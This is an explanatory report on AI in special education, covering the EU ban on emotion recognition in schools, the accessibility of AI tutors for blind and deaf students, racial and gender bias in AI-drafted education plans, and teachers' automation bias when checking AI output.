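The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Limante, 2026, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*). It covers inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face or voice.

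The Act cites the weak science behind emotion recognition. Kupiec argues in *Teaching without emotions* that the main reason to ban it in schools is the school's power over its students, who can't easily refuse or dispute a judgement about their feelings. On that view, better accuracy for autistic students wouldn't make the practice acceptable.

There are two exceptions, both narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the medical exception covers therapeutic uses in certified medical devices but not general monitoring of stress or well-being. The safety exception is for protecting life and health, so a school couldn't use it to justify detecting exam fraud.

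The table combines examples for schools from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026) with the Future of Privacy Forum's point about text.

| Use | Under the ban |
|---|---|
| A school infers students' interest and attention with emotion recognition | Prohibited |
| A school tracks eye movements in an online exam | Allowed |
| The same exam software also detects anxiety | Prohibited |
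| A student uses an emotion-sensing language app outside school | Allowed |
| The school requires that app | Prohibited |
| Software infers emotions from written text | Outside the ban |

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, agrees with the Commission. Its *Prohibited practices* lists an AI system that monitors students' attention as an example of what the Act forbids, even though attention isn't obviously an emotion.

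It is less clear how the ban applies to software that tracks clicks and typing. A tutor that offers a hint after three wrong answers doesn't need to infer an emotion, so the ban shouldn't affect it. One that infers frustration from typing rhythm is probably prohibited, since HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission's guidelines cover keystrokes. A tutor that infers boredom from the time a student takes on each exercise falls between these cases, because boredom is a feeling but answer times may not count as biometric data.

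It is also unclear whether the ban covers exam software that infers an intention to cheat. Kupiec thinks it should, while the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the article mentions emotions, not intentions. The Commission's guidelines won't settle such questions, because they are not binding and *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

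The ban does little about accusations of cheating. Exam monitoring falls into the Act's high-risk category, whose duties start in December 2027. Limante places homework plagiarism checkers outside that category, and detectors of AI-written homework might fall outside it for the same reason.

### Students who cannot easily ask for help

Some students can't tell a teacher that they are stuck, because they don't speak or don't recognize the problem. For them, a system that detects boredom or frustration could be an accommodation. Standen and colleagues argue that it would also help teachers decide which students need close attention at a given moment.

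A trial of MaTHiSiS involved 67 students aged 6 to 18 with intellectual disabilities. Each student alternated between sessions in which the system chose material using both emotional state and achievement, and sessions in which it used achievement alone. Students were significantly more engaged and less bored when the system took their emotional state into account, but they didn't achieve significantly more. The researchers think longer use would be needed to show an effect on learning.

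The system's training method also suited these students better than that of a standard emotion model. The recordings were labelled by teachers and trained researchers who knew the students, because the students couldn't reliably label their own feelings and might show them in unusual ways.

One result linked frustration to higher achievement, perhaps because students get frustrated when they attempt something difficult. If so, software that makes the work easier at every sign of frustration could interrupt useful effort. It would be safer for the software to alert a teaching assistant who knows the student than to change the exercise automatically.

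An EU school that used MaTHiSiS with its cameras on would very likely break the ban, because the system infers boredom from faces for teaching rather than medical purposes. A simpler tool would be enough for many students. If Callum hasn't answered after 30 seconds, a tutor can offer to read the question aloud without guessing how he feels. That won't work for a student with profound disabilities who can't respond to the offer. For that student, a change in posture or expression may be the only sign that something is wrong.

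## AI tutors for blind and deaf students

An AI tutor can fail blind and deaf students before it assesses any of their work. A blind student might open a geometry problem whose side lengths appear only in a picture, while a deaf classmate might have a tutor that asks its questions aloud and waits for a spoken answer. Neither can start the exercise, however much mathematics they know.

### Screen readers and the tutor's interface

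Ruth uses a screen reader, software that reads out the text and buttons on a page or sends them to a braille display. It can only work with what the page provides as text, so it can't convey a diagram without a written description or an equation inserted as a picture. Even an equation written as text can be ambiguous, because 1/(x + 1) and 1/x + 1 may both come out as "one over x plus one" unless the page also encodes the formula's structure.

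When an AI tutor replies in a chat window, Ruth may not know the reply has arrived unless the page's code makes her screen reader announce it. She can't drag labels onto a diagram with a mouse, so she needs a way to do this from the keyboard. She hears a table of 20 numbers one cell at a time, so a time limit that suits students who can glance at the table will cut her off, as Callum's did. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, address all these barriers.

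No one seems to have published an accessibility test of a named AI tutor, so the nearest evidence concerns general chatbots. In July 2026, Amado-Salvatierra (2026), in *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials*, looked for companies' accessibility reports and found one for Gemini's web interface and one for a Claude iPhone app, but none for ChatGPT. University accessibility offices had found unlabelled controls in NotebookLM, a Google tool that summarizes study materials.

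Automated checkers aren't conclusive either, because they can disagree. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes an early comparison in which Google's Bard passed one checker, but a second checker found 26 coding problems of one type. ChatGPT failed the first checker, but the second found no problems of that type.

A chat window that blind people can use is not hard to build. *Touching or Chatting* (He, McCracken and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed with a blind co-author. It announces when the AI is preparing a reply, reads out each reply, labels who wrote each message, and marks messages as headings so users can jump between them. Twelve blind or low-vision adults used it in sessions of about two hours, but the study compared ways of learning about charts and did not test the chat window against others.

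The materials a chatbot produces can be inaccessible too. Amado-Salvatierra asked a general-purpose model for five kinds of teaching materials, including documents, slides and video. The materials met 24.2% of the accessibility criteria on average after an ordinary request, and 96.7% when the request spelled out accessibility requirements. One person scored one item of each kind for each request. Because the detailed request covered much the same requirements as the scoring sheet, the result shows that the model can follow such instructions. No blind student tried the materials.

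Another approach is to design for sound from the start. *AI for Accessible Education* (Yang and Taele, 2025) reports that Audemy, an audio-based AI learning platform, serves more than 2,000 blind and visually impaired students. More than 20 educators advised on its design. Ben could not use an audio-only tutor, though, so it would also need a text version.

### AI descriptions of diagrams and graphs

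Many language models can now take in images, so a tutor could describe the diagram to Ruth. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind or low-vision adults an app built on GPT-4o and studied two weeks of everyday use. The app's first descriptions of their photos averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. It got 22.2% of them wrong and declined to answer another 10.8%. When the questions concerned text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained invented details. Many errors were small but important, such as giving a dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

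GPT-4o dates from 2024, and these were everyday photos rather than schoolwork. Newer models read simple diagrams well. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) tested models on drawings of grids with some lines missing. A recent Gemini model copied most of the small drawings exactly, but on large ones it missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones. On a ten-by-ten grid that comes to two or three missed lines, and one is enough to change the answer to a question about a circuit or a network.

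In research cited by Amado-Salvatierra, AI descriptions of science and mathematics images looked similar to human ones but more often omitted an axis label, a data point or a step in a diagram. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) reports that human-written descriptions of such images get higher quality ratings. Published error rates for AI readings of equations are hard to find.

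One remedy is to generate a chart's description from its data instead of its image. *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) did this for a type of chart that shows overlapping sets, and found the descriptions more consistent in quality than those written by language models, which sometimes contained false statements. A tutor that draws its own graphs already has their data and could describe them in the same way.

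Even an accurate description may not give a student a sense of a chart's shape. In a study by He and colleagues, 12 participants learned two unfamiliar chart types from written instructions and a GPT-5.2 chatbot, with a 3D-printed chart to touch for one of the two. Eleven preferred having the printed chart, and the twelfth said it depended on the chart's complexity. But participants gave fully correct answers to only 30% of questions about the chart type with the printed chart and 32% without it, a difference of one answer out of 60 per condition. The participants were adults who read braille, so the result may not hold for a child who is new to graphs.

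### Why a blind student can't catch a wrong description

Suppose Ruth's picture shows a triangle with sides of 6 and 8 that meet at a right angle, and the problem asks for the third side, which is 10. The AI description puts the right angle at the wrong corner, which makes 8 the longest side. Ruth applies Pythagoras's theorem correctly to the description and gets √(64 − 36), or about 5.3. The tutor marks her wrong, and her teacher sees a wrong answer to a Pythagoras problem. A sighted student would notice the mistake in the description by looking at the picture, but Ruth has only the description, which is internally consistent.

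Blind people who rely on AI descriptions check for mistakes by comparing apps, retaking photos or asking someone sighted. But *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites a study in which blind and low-vision people caught only half of an object recognizer's errors, even though they were handling the objects. A blind student can't pick up a triangle in a diagram to check an AI tutor's description of it. Linking the description to its source doesn't help much either, because returning to the original document may not be a practical check for a blind reader, as *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) points out. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) attributes misplaced trust to systems that give blind users no accessible way to detect errors, rather than to poor judgement.

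Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested a remedy with 15 blind adults, some of whom could perceive light. Their software had each of three models describe an image three times, then summarized where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed. Participants correctly identified seven false claims across 45 viewings of single descriptions, compared with 63 across 45 viewings with the summaries. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7 when they had the summaries.

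The increase is partly because nine descriptions contain more false claims to find than one. False alarms also rose, from five to 13. The method can't reveal a mistake that every description shares. In Liu's experiment, the model read each drawing twice and checked close-ups wherever the two readings differed. When both readings used the same upright drawing, the model copied only 57 of 96 large grids exactly. When the second reading used a rotated copy, the number rose to 86, because the model made different mistakes on the rotated copy. A tutor could run this check before Ruth hears anything, although Liu tried it only on artificial drawings.

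### Captions

A deaf student can use a talking tutor if it displays its words. When the tutor writes each reply before a synthetic voice reads it out, the text serves as an exact caption. Automatic captions matter more for videos and live lessons, where software has to recognize a person's speech.

Even the best speech recognizers get 5–12% of words wrong in spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). Automatic captions did worse on live television, with an average word error rate of 17.2% across the 70 clips studied in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026). Trained evaluators also scored the captions by how serious the errors were, and only four of the 70 automatic sets met the standard for good captions. The original broadcast captions, most of which people had probably produced, did little better, with 11 sets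 meeting it.

The researchers also asked 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate the clips. Delay had a large effect. Broadcast captions scored 5.09 out of 7 when synchronized with the sound, but 3.66 with their original delay, typically seven to 12 seconds. Automatic captions scored 5.20 with no delay and 4.81 with a two-second delay. A school can synchronize the captions on a recorded lesson. In a live lesson, people can correct automatic captions as they appear, an approach described in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025).

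Children may find the same captions harder to use than the participants in the television study did. About three-quarters of those participants had a university degree, and 87% rated their English as highly proficient. A student also has to look away from the captions to see what the teacher is pointing at.

Deaf students have trouble catching caption errors for much the same reason that Ruth can't catch a wrong description. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* compared how people and speech recognizers handled Arabic speech in noise. People mostly left out words they couldn't identify, while the software more often supplied plausible wrong ones. Ben would know from a gap that something was missing, but if the caption reads "fifteen" when the teacher said "fifty", he has no reason to doubt it.

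### Recognizing deaf speakers

Some deaf students speak, and a voice tutor has to understand them. *Automated Speech Intelligibility Assessment Using AI-Based Transcription* (Zhang, Sebastian and Monaghan, 2025) used recordings of 58 five-year-olds repeating short sentences such as "That is a big bed". It compared Whisper's transcripts with transcripts written by adults who had no experience of deaf children's speech.

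| Children | Whisper's word error rate | Adult listeners' word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 with normal hearing | 20.5% | 15–19% |
| 10 with cochlear implants | 22.8% | 19–21% |
| 24 with hearing aids | 40.7% | 31–33% |

The children with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, had much greater hearing loss than those with hearing aids, yet Whisper transcribed their speech more accurately. A school therefore can't predict from a hearing test whether a voice tutor will work. The error rates may overstate Whisper's mistakes because they include any words the children repeated wrongly. But the children spoke into headset microphones in a quiet room and had no other disabilities, so classroom results would probably be worse.

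Deaf and hard-of-hearing adults also report very different experiences with voice assistants. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing adults to try several ways of giving commands to Amazon's Alexa. Of the seven who already spoke to a voice assistant at home, one said it understood them all of the time and two said less than half of the time.

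Training captioning software on one person's voice reduces its errors. In *EvolveCaptions* (2025), 12 deaf or hard-of-hearing adults each read five scripts aloud. After each of the first four, a hearing partner corrected the captions, and the speaker recorded new sentences containing the words the software had missed. Retraining on these recordings, a median of about four and a half minutes per speaker, lowered the median word error rate from 49.5% to 34.5%, and every speaker's captions improved. The error rate remained high partly because the researchers used a small version of Whisper that they could retrain in under a minute.

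A tutor can also let students use it without speaking. DeVries and colleagues tested a touchscreen on which ChatGPT suggested likely commands. The 20 participants rated it about as usable as speech, but a study that small could have missed a moderate difference. Suggested commands suit tasks such as switching on lights, but a student explaining a method needs to be able to write freely.

### Sign language and written English

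Writing freely may also be hard for Ben because English may be his second language. American Sign Language (ASL) has its own grammar, separate from English. *JSL-DC* (2026) reports that 95% of deaf children have hearing parents, who often don't sign. *Virtual Reality in Sign Language Education* (2025) reports that only 5–10% of deaf people learn ASL from birth at home and that most students first encounter sign language at school. A child may therefore start learning to read English without hearing it well and without a full first language to build on. Many other deaf students grow up with spoken English, but even among the caption study's eight researchers, half use written English as a second language.

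If Ben misunderstands a written word problem, the tutor will measure his English along with his mathematics. A tutor that signed could avoid this, but it would have to follow signing through a camera, including the facial expressions that carry part of the grammar. Training such a tutor requires video of many people signing. The largest collection described in *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) has nearly 1,000 hours from more than 2,500 signers, which is orders of magnitude less data than developers have for text or speech.

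Most collections are far smaller. *Studies on Sign Language Retrieval in Low-Resource Dictionary Settings* (2026) uses ASL-Citizen for training, which has 83,399 clips of 2,731 signs from 52 people, or about 30 clips per sign. A model trained on so few signers can learn their habits along with the signs. The Icelandic collection in *Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language* (2026) has 33 signers, and only one is left-handed. If developers train on that person's videos, they have no other left-handed signer to test on. Mirroring the videos can help a model recognize left-handed signing, but it doesn't help with regional signs or the way children sign.

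School subjects need vocabulary that general sign-language datasets may lack. Khandaqji (2025) had to create a dataset of 41 mathematical signs in Palestinian Sign Language for *Enhancing Mathematics Learning for Hard-of-Hearing Students*. That could be enough for a student to sign an answer, but not to explain how they got it.

Tools that teach signs have an easier task because the expected sign is set in advance, like the printed word in a reading tutor. The Japanese Sign Language dataset in *JSL-DC* is meant for such tools. Its vocabulary was chosen to help hearing parents communicate with deaf children, and deaf people who use the language every day recorded all the signs.

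DeVries and colleagues describe a study in which 23 deaf participants controlled a smart home in ASL while a hidden human operator stood in for sign-recognition software and relayed their commands. Participants gave signing an average usability score of 71.6 out of 100, compared with 61.4 for Alexa's touchscreen and 56.3 for phone apps. The study also identified 117 signs that a smart-home assistant would need to recognize. A mathematics tutor would need to recognize many more and interpret them in whole sentences.

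## Education plans drafted by AI

A bad individualized education program (IEP) can misdirect a student's lessons for a whole year, because teachers have to follow the plan and tutoring software may draw exercises and settings from it. In the CDT surveys, more than half of US special education teachers had used AI to help develop IEPs or 504 plans.

### What the plan decides

Parents, teachers, specialists and sometimes the student write the IEP together. They first record what the student can do now, then agree on the year's goals, services and accommodations, according to *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025) by Foo Law Lab, a Georgetown University group that tests technology products against state law. The lab says this usually takes several days of consultations and evaluations.

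Callum's plan might record that he reads 60 words a minute from a fourth-grade text and set a goal of 85 by next spring. It might also provide for half an hour with a reading specialist four days a week and, as an accommodation, for someone to read mathematics questions aloud to him. The goal determines what the specialist teaches and what the school measures. His mathematics teacher and whoever sets up his AI tutor know from the accommodation that he shouldn't have to read the questions himself.

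Callum already knows how to multiply, but the tutor's dashboard shows multiplication in red next to his name. If his teacher pastes that record into a chatbot and asks what he should work on, the chatbot will probably suggest a multiplication goal. Callum could then spend a year on practice he doesn't need, even if the school follows his plan correctly.

Blad (2025) reports in *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* that MagicSchool AI and Playground IEP sell programs that help write IEPs, track data and adapt lessons to a student's goals. A single program could therefore write Callum's goal, adapt his lessons to it and report his progress, all based on the same mistaken estimate.

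### How teachers use AI to write a plan

Few special education teachers use AI to write entire plans. Government Technology reports that in the 2025 CDT survey, 31% used AI to look for trends in a student's progress, 30% to summarize plans, 28% to help choose accommodations and 21% to write the narrative section. The share who used it to write plans in full was 15%, up from 8% a year earlier. NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026) describes these teachers as relying entirely on AI, but the survey answer does not establish that, because a teacher can revise a plan after a chatbot writes it.

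Casey Celeste, a teacher in Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026), tells ChatGPT everything she knows about a child except the name, including reading level, recent test results, interests and frustrations. ChatGPT then organizes the notes, drafts goals and suggests ways to measure progress. Many of her students don't speak, so she also asks it how to find out what they know.

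Mary Acebu, a California teacher interviewed by NPR, built her own chatbots with a tool her district had vetted and gave them the state's education standards. She used to spend about 45 minutes on three or four goals for one student, much of it looking for the right standard in a thick binder. Specialized plan generators require much less work from the teacher, who fills in a short form and gets a complete plan within seconds.

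*How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026) describes a school district that cut its IEP preparation time by half. Celeste estimates that a solid IEP takes four to six hours without AI and less than half as long with it. For a teacher with 20 students, cutting five hours to two and a half would save 50 hours a year. Blad cites research by Elizabeth Bettini of Boston University, who found that special education teachers work about ten hours a week outside the school day. The saving would equal about five weeks of that overtime.

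The figure of "up to six weeks" a year, which K-12 Dive repeats from CDT, is less useful here because it applies to teachers who use AI tools every week and isn't specific to IEPs.

How teachers save time matters as much as how much they save. Acebu loses nothing by not leafing through a binder, but a teacher who saves the same half hour by not thinking about which goal the child needs has skipped the main part of the job.

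### The Khanmigo experiment

Khanmigo includes an IEP assistant for teachers. Hardy tested it in July 2024 to find out whether a student's race would change the plan. The assistant's form has four boxes, and Hardy filled them in like this:

| Box | What Hardy typed |
|---|---|
| Learning environment | third grade math class |
| Disability category | student is Black / Hispanic / White |
| Current challenges | struggling in class |
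| Current strengths | good at sports |

Submitting the same text twice produced the same plan, so Hardy varied the text by putting zero, one or two extra spaces in each of the last three boxes. Extra spaces don't change the meaning, but they change the tokens the model receives, which was enough to change the plan. This gave 27 versions for each group, or 81 plans in total.

Hardy then removed duplicates and six plans that did not follow the prompt and dealt with sixth-grade reading instead. Hardy read the remaining 69 plans and coded the help they recommended by hand. The table gives the share of plans containing each recommendation.

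| Recommendation | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23 plans) | White (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching by the teacher | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone else | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Short-term behaviour goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Movement breaks | 64% | 83% | 38% |
| Regular behaviour check-ins | 40% | 39% | 29% |
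| A system for rewarding good behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The AI-drafted plans were much more likely to give white students extra teaching, the most expensive kind of help on the list, while Black students got more timers, routines and behaviour goals. Every plan included a system for rewarding good behaviour, although nothing in the prompt mentioned bad behaviour.

If a school followed these plans, a Black child who was behind in mathematics could get a timer while a white child got a teacher. A timer could make things worse for a slow reader like Callum.

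### How far to trust the result

Hardy's prompts were deliberately poor. They gave a race in the disability box, named no disability anywhere, and used the vague phrase "struggling in class". The experiment therefore doesn't measure bias against disabled students. Like the experiments on explanations, it is also weakened by giving the model little beyond a label.

Sixteen of the recommendations Hardy counted varied between plans, and 11 of them differed significantly by race. Chance alone would produce about one, so the number of comparisons doesn't explain the differences. However, the significance tests treat the 69 plans as independent observations, although all 25 plans for Black students came from one prompt with different spacing. The result holds when the spacing changes, but it might not if the teacher wrote "finds fractions hard" instead of "struggling in class".

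Hardy also included no plans for a student of unstated race, so it isn't possible to tell whether the assistant gave Black students less teaching than usual or white students more.

Khanmigo has had more than two years to change since then, so the percentages may not describe it today. The experiment is more useful as a test of common safeguards. Khan Academy had already fine-tuned its model, written instructions to steer it, monitored conversations for inappropriate use and paid attention to "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad output. Hardy concludes that the industry's best practices aren't enough, but doesn't call Khanmigo a poor product.

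A teacher would have had little chance of noticing the pattern, because a teacher sees one plan for one child, and each plan had the same layout and confident tone. Some other faults were easier to spot. Most of the plans included training for school staff, which doesn't belong in a child's IEP, and some required stretch breaks to relate directly to the lesson's objectives.

### Two other plan generators

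Foo Law Lab tested the public demonstrations of MagicSchool's and Playground's generators. It gave MagicSchool descriptions of two autistic students that differed only in gender. Only the boy's plan listed strengths in technology and science, although the prompt had listed no interests for either student. Playground gave a girl a social science goal about women's contributions to history but gave a boy no such goal.

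These examples are weaker evidence than they look. The lab never got the same plan twice from the same prompt, so a single difference between a boy's plan and a girl's could be chance. The lab's summary also gives examples instead of counts. Khanmigo's assistant returned identical plans for identical text, so random variation is less of a concern in Hardy's comparison.

Random variation between versions of a plan is a problem in itself, because the student's needs are the same in each. For a ten-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, one version offered a quiet space for prayer, while another sent the student to a monthly cultural and religious discussion group.

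Both products also added details that were not in the prompt. When a prompt left out the grade and topic, Playground's tool defaulted to fifth grade and "self-regulation". MagicSchool's treated autistic students as having sensory problems and trouble with transitions. If Imran's teacher had typed only "autistic, twelve", his plan could have included goals for difficulties nobody had seen in him. A teacher who knows him well could delete those goals, but a new teacher might think they were based on findings about him.

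Most of the generated plans set a target of 80% success, whatever the skill. That is too low for reading, because a child who misreads one word in five can't follow a story, and for crossing the road, where failing one time in five is dangerous. The lab points out that people overuse the 80% target too. Teachers' older software also offers menus of ready-made goals. Olivia Coleman of the University of Central Florida is reviewing 1,100 plans written before consumer chatbots, and she told Blad that she can often tell which ones share an author because the wording repeats.

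### The University of Virginia study

Many human-written plans are generic, so the fair comparison is between AI goals and the goals teachers actually write. Danielle Waterfield of the University of Virginia led a study making this comparison with Coleman and others, involving 56 special educators in 22 states. According to Edutopia, experienced teachers read a student profile covering the disability, past performance and areas of need, and wrote IEP goals for that student. They then used ChatGPT to draft goals from the same profile.

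The researchers compared the two sets of goals on six qualities, including clarity, measurability and timeliness, and found no statistically significant difference. According to Blad, experienced special educators made the comparison. Most of the participating teachers thought the AI goals were at least as good as a special education teacher's.

This result makes a large gap in rated quality unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the goals were equally good. If each of the 56 teachers contributed one pair of ratings, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations and would often have missed a smaller one.

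The harder question is what the ratings measure. Here are two goals for Callum:

- By May, given 20 multiplication word problems, Callum will solve 16 correctly in three consecutive weekly checks.
- By May, given a fourth-grade word problem, Callum will read it aloud with no more than one error and explain what it asks, in three consecutive weekly checks.

Both are clear, measurable and tied to a date, so both should score well, but only the second deals with his actual difficulty. A reviewer who knew Callum would see this immediately, but one who had only a profile with the words "weak in multiplication" might prefer the first.

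The study also gave the teachers and ChatGPT the same written profile. This tests drafting fairly, but it removes the teacher's main advantage, which is having watched the child. Similar ratings therefore support using AI to turn a teacher's knowledge into a well-formed goal, but not to decide what the goal should be. Waterfield also warns against using it for finished products.

### Less experienced teachers

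AI seems to help less experienced teachers more. In a randomized trial by Rakap, 22 novice special education teachers wrote goals for autistic students. Those who used ChatGPT wrote higher-rated goals in less time, and their goals covered the students' specific strengths and needs more fully.

A second trial randomly assigned 30 teachers of autistic preschoolers to two groups. Both groups got written guidance on goals, and one also got a handout on using ChatGPT. On a ten-point scale, the ChatGPT group's goals scored between 9.1 and 10 and the other group's between 5.5 and 9.2, according to Government Technology. The ChatGPT group's scores were so close to the maximum that the scale can hardly distinguish a good AI-assisted goal from an excellent one.

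Content also differed in the second trial. Teachers without ChatGPT concentrated on behaviour and early academic skills, while those with it also covered communication, movement and self-care, according to a literature review in NASET's *June 2026* (2026), a journal issue from a US association of special education teachers. A prompt to consider self-care is useful because a busy beginner may well forget it, but covering more areas isn't automatically better for a child who has one urgent problem.

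Novices gain the most from AI, but they are also the least able to tell when a polished goal is wrong for the child. The ratings in these trials cover only the written goals, so they can't show whether the children learned more.

### Whether the saved time makes better plans

The case for using AI to draft education plans starts with teacher shortages and heavy workloads. In the 2024–25 school year, 45 states reported shortages of special education teachers, according to NPR. Celeste told Edutopia that she had gone three years without planning time or a lunch break. One of Acebu's colleagues, who had been at the school for 22 years, tried her chatbot after his caseload jumped. He wished his work were two jobs, one for the paperwork and one for the children.

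Supporters argue that a chatbot can take over the formal requirements, which leaves the team more time to check that the plan reflects what the child needs. Acebu, who was her district's teacher of the year, says she now has time to talk to her students, one of whom went from not reading at the start of seventh grade to reading confidently in eighth. She credits AI with part of this progress, but one student's experience isn't enough to separate the effect of the software from that of her teaching.

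Ariana Aboulafia, who led the writing of CDT's report on AI in special education, calls the tools "a Band-Aid" for overworked teachers. She also worries that models built on pattern recognition are to some extent "inherently incompatible with a process that legally requires individualization". That objection seems too strong as a general rule, because teachers rely on patterns too, and a model given two pages of observations can write something specific to the child. It applies much better to Hardy's four short entries, because a plan can only be as individual as the information the teacher enters, and a form that accepts four vague phrases makes generic output more likely.

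A finished draft can also weaken discussion of the goals at the planning meeting. Parents and specialists are supposed to work out the goals together, but people who receive ten polished pages tend to correct details instead of asking whether the main goal is right. Automation bias makes this more likely. The NASET review raises the case of a parent who asks where a goal came from and a teacher who can't explain it. That teacher may also struggle to teach towards the goal.

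The lab's most practical suggestion is to have generators produce bullet points instead of prose, so that a trained person has to develop each one. This would deliberately give up some of the time saved. Coleman and Waterfield recommend checking drafts for bias, telling the rest of the team which parts AI wrote, and keeping a record of the edits. The record would show whether anyone had changed the draft, but not whether a teacher who left it unchanged had considered it carefully or hadn't read it.

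States have started to take positions on using AI to draft education plans. Blad reports that Georgia's guidance tells educators not to use AI for high-stakes purposes such as IEPs. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities* accepts the use of AI and asks schools to inform families.

Schools could also save teachers time without AI. Bettini suggests protecting time in the school day for writing plans and having office staff schedule meetings and make copies. These changes wouldn't affect the content of the plans, but unlike a free chatbot, they cost money.

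### Detailed descriptions and private records

An IEP is one of the most sensitive documents a school holds because it can contain a diagnosis, test results and an account of a child's worst behaviour. CoSN's *A Three-Level Solution* explains that two federal laws, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act and the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, require schools to limit access to such information, partly to prevent stigma and discrimination. A teacher who pastes a student's test results into an unsecured chatbot may break the law.

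Some of these chatbots prompt users for this kind of information. Blad describes one that a ChatGPT user built from New York State guidance. It prompts teachers for the student's disability category, behaviours and strengths, then for more information.

District-approved tools are safer because the district can check the vendor and set terms for the data. The vendor still holds a copy of the student's record, which a breach could expose. Teachers also use free tools, with or without their district's knowledge.

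Leaving out the student's name, as Celeste and Acebu do, protects her privacy less than it seems to. If Ruth is the only blind student in her school, "a blind seventh-grader" identifies her to anyone who knows the school. Adding her reading level, her hobbies and what upsets her makes the plan more individual but also makes her easier to recognize. The advice to tell the AI everything about the child therefore conflicts with the advice to protect the child's identity, especially for children with rare disabilities. A secure tool reduces this conflict, but a teacher with only a free chatbot has to choose between a vaguer plan and a greater risk to the child's privacy.

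### Parents with their own AI

In the CDT survey, 64% of the 336 parents whose child had an IEP or 504 plan thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI in developing the plans. The question covered "developing or informing" a plan, so the result doesn't show that these parents would accept one written entirely by AI.

In *Parents Are Bringing AI to the IEP Meeting. How Should Teachers Respond?*, Stone reports that parents also use AI to put the plan into plain language, explain their rights, suggest questions and propose goals. Some have created goals for home to match the school's. Using AI can reduce the imbalance in meetings where a parent may face several professionals who write such documents every month.

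AI can also create more paperwork. Phyllis Wolfram, who heads an association of special education administrators, told Stone that a parent's AI-written submission of 20 or 30 pages can take a teacher most of a day to read. A teacher short of time might ask a chatbot to summarize it, and the summary could omit a request that mattered to the family.

Privacy law restricts what schools disclose, but it doesn't stop parents from uploading their own child's records to an AI tool. The risk to the child is similar in both cases, since the tool's provider may train on the data or suffer a breach. Stone's interviewees want parents to disclose their use of AI, which is easier to ask for if teachers disclose theirs first.

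Mistakes have more serious consequences once a disagreement becomes a legal dispute. *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?* (Arundel, 2026) reports that a technical assistance center has published a guide for parents on using AI in disagreements with schools. In a federal case in Utah, the parents of an autistic boy tried to bring claims from more than two years earlier, citing court decisions that AI had invented. In May 2026, the court rejected the older claims and ordered the family's lawyer to pay the school district $7,000.

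## Whether teachers catch the AI's mistakes

Most proposals for using AI in schools rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, and some laws require human oversight. Teachers already have this job when they rescore a reading in Amira or sign off an education plan that a chatbot drafted. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well teachers do it.

Evidence on automation bias from outside education is discouraging. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites research in which people using a reliable but imperfect aid missed 55% of the problems it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice almost every time. Teachers could make both errors, overlooking a struggling reader because the dashboard wrongly shows green, or planning a multiplication lesson for Callum because it wrongly shows red.

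The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI.

### The Greek grading experiment

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece with an online survey. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the exercise had either four right answers, which deserved an 8, or one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

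The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the correct mark. A teacher who accepted the suggested 5 would be three points away.

| Correct mark | Suggested mark | Supposed source | Average distance from the correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | Colleague | 1.38 |
| 8 | 5 | AI | 1.58 |
| 2 | 5 | Colleague | 1.93 |
| 2 | 5 | AI | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. The averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background increases the difference to 0.30 points, the basis for the study's headline figure of 22%.

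These averages don't show how often teachers corrected the mark. An average distance of 1.58 could mean that about half of the teachers accepted the 5 and the rest gave an 8, or that they all gave a mark about halfway between the two.

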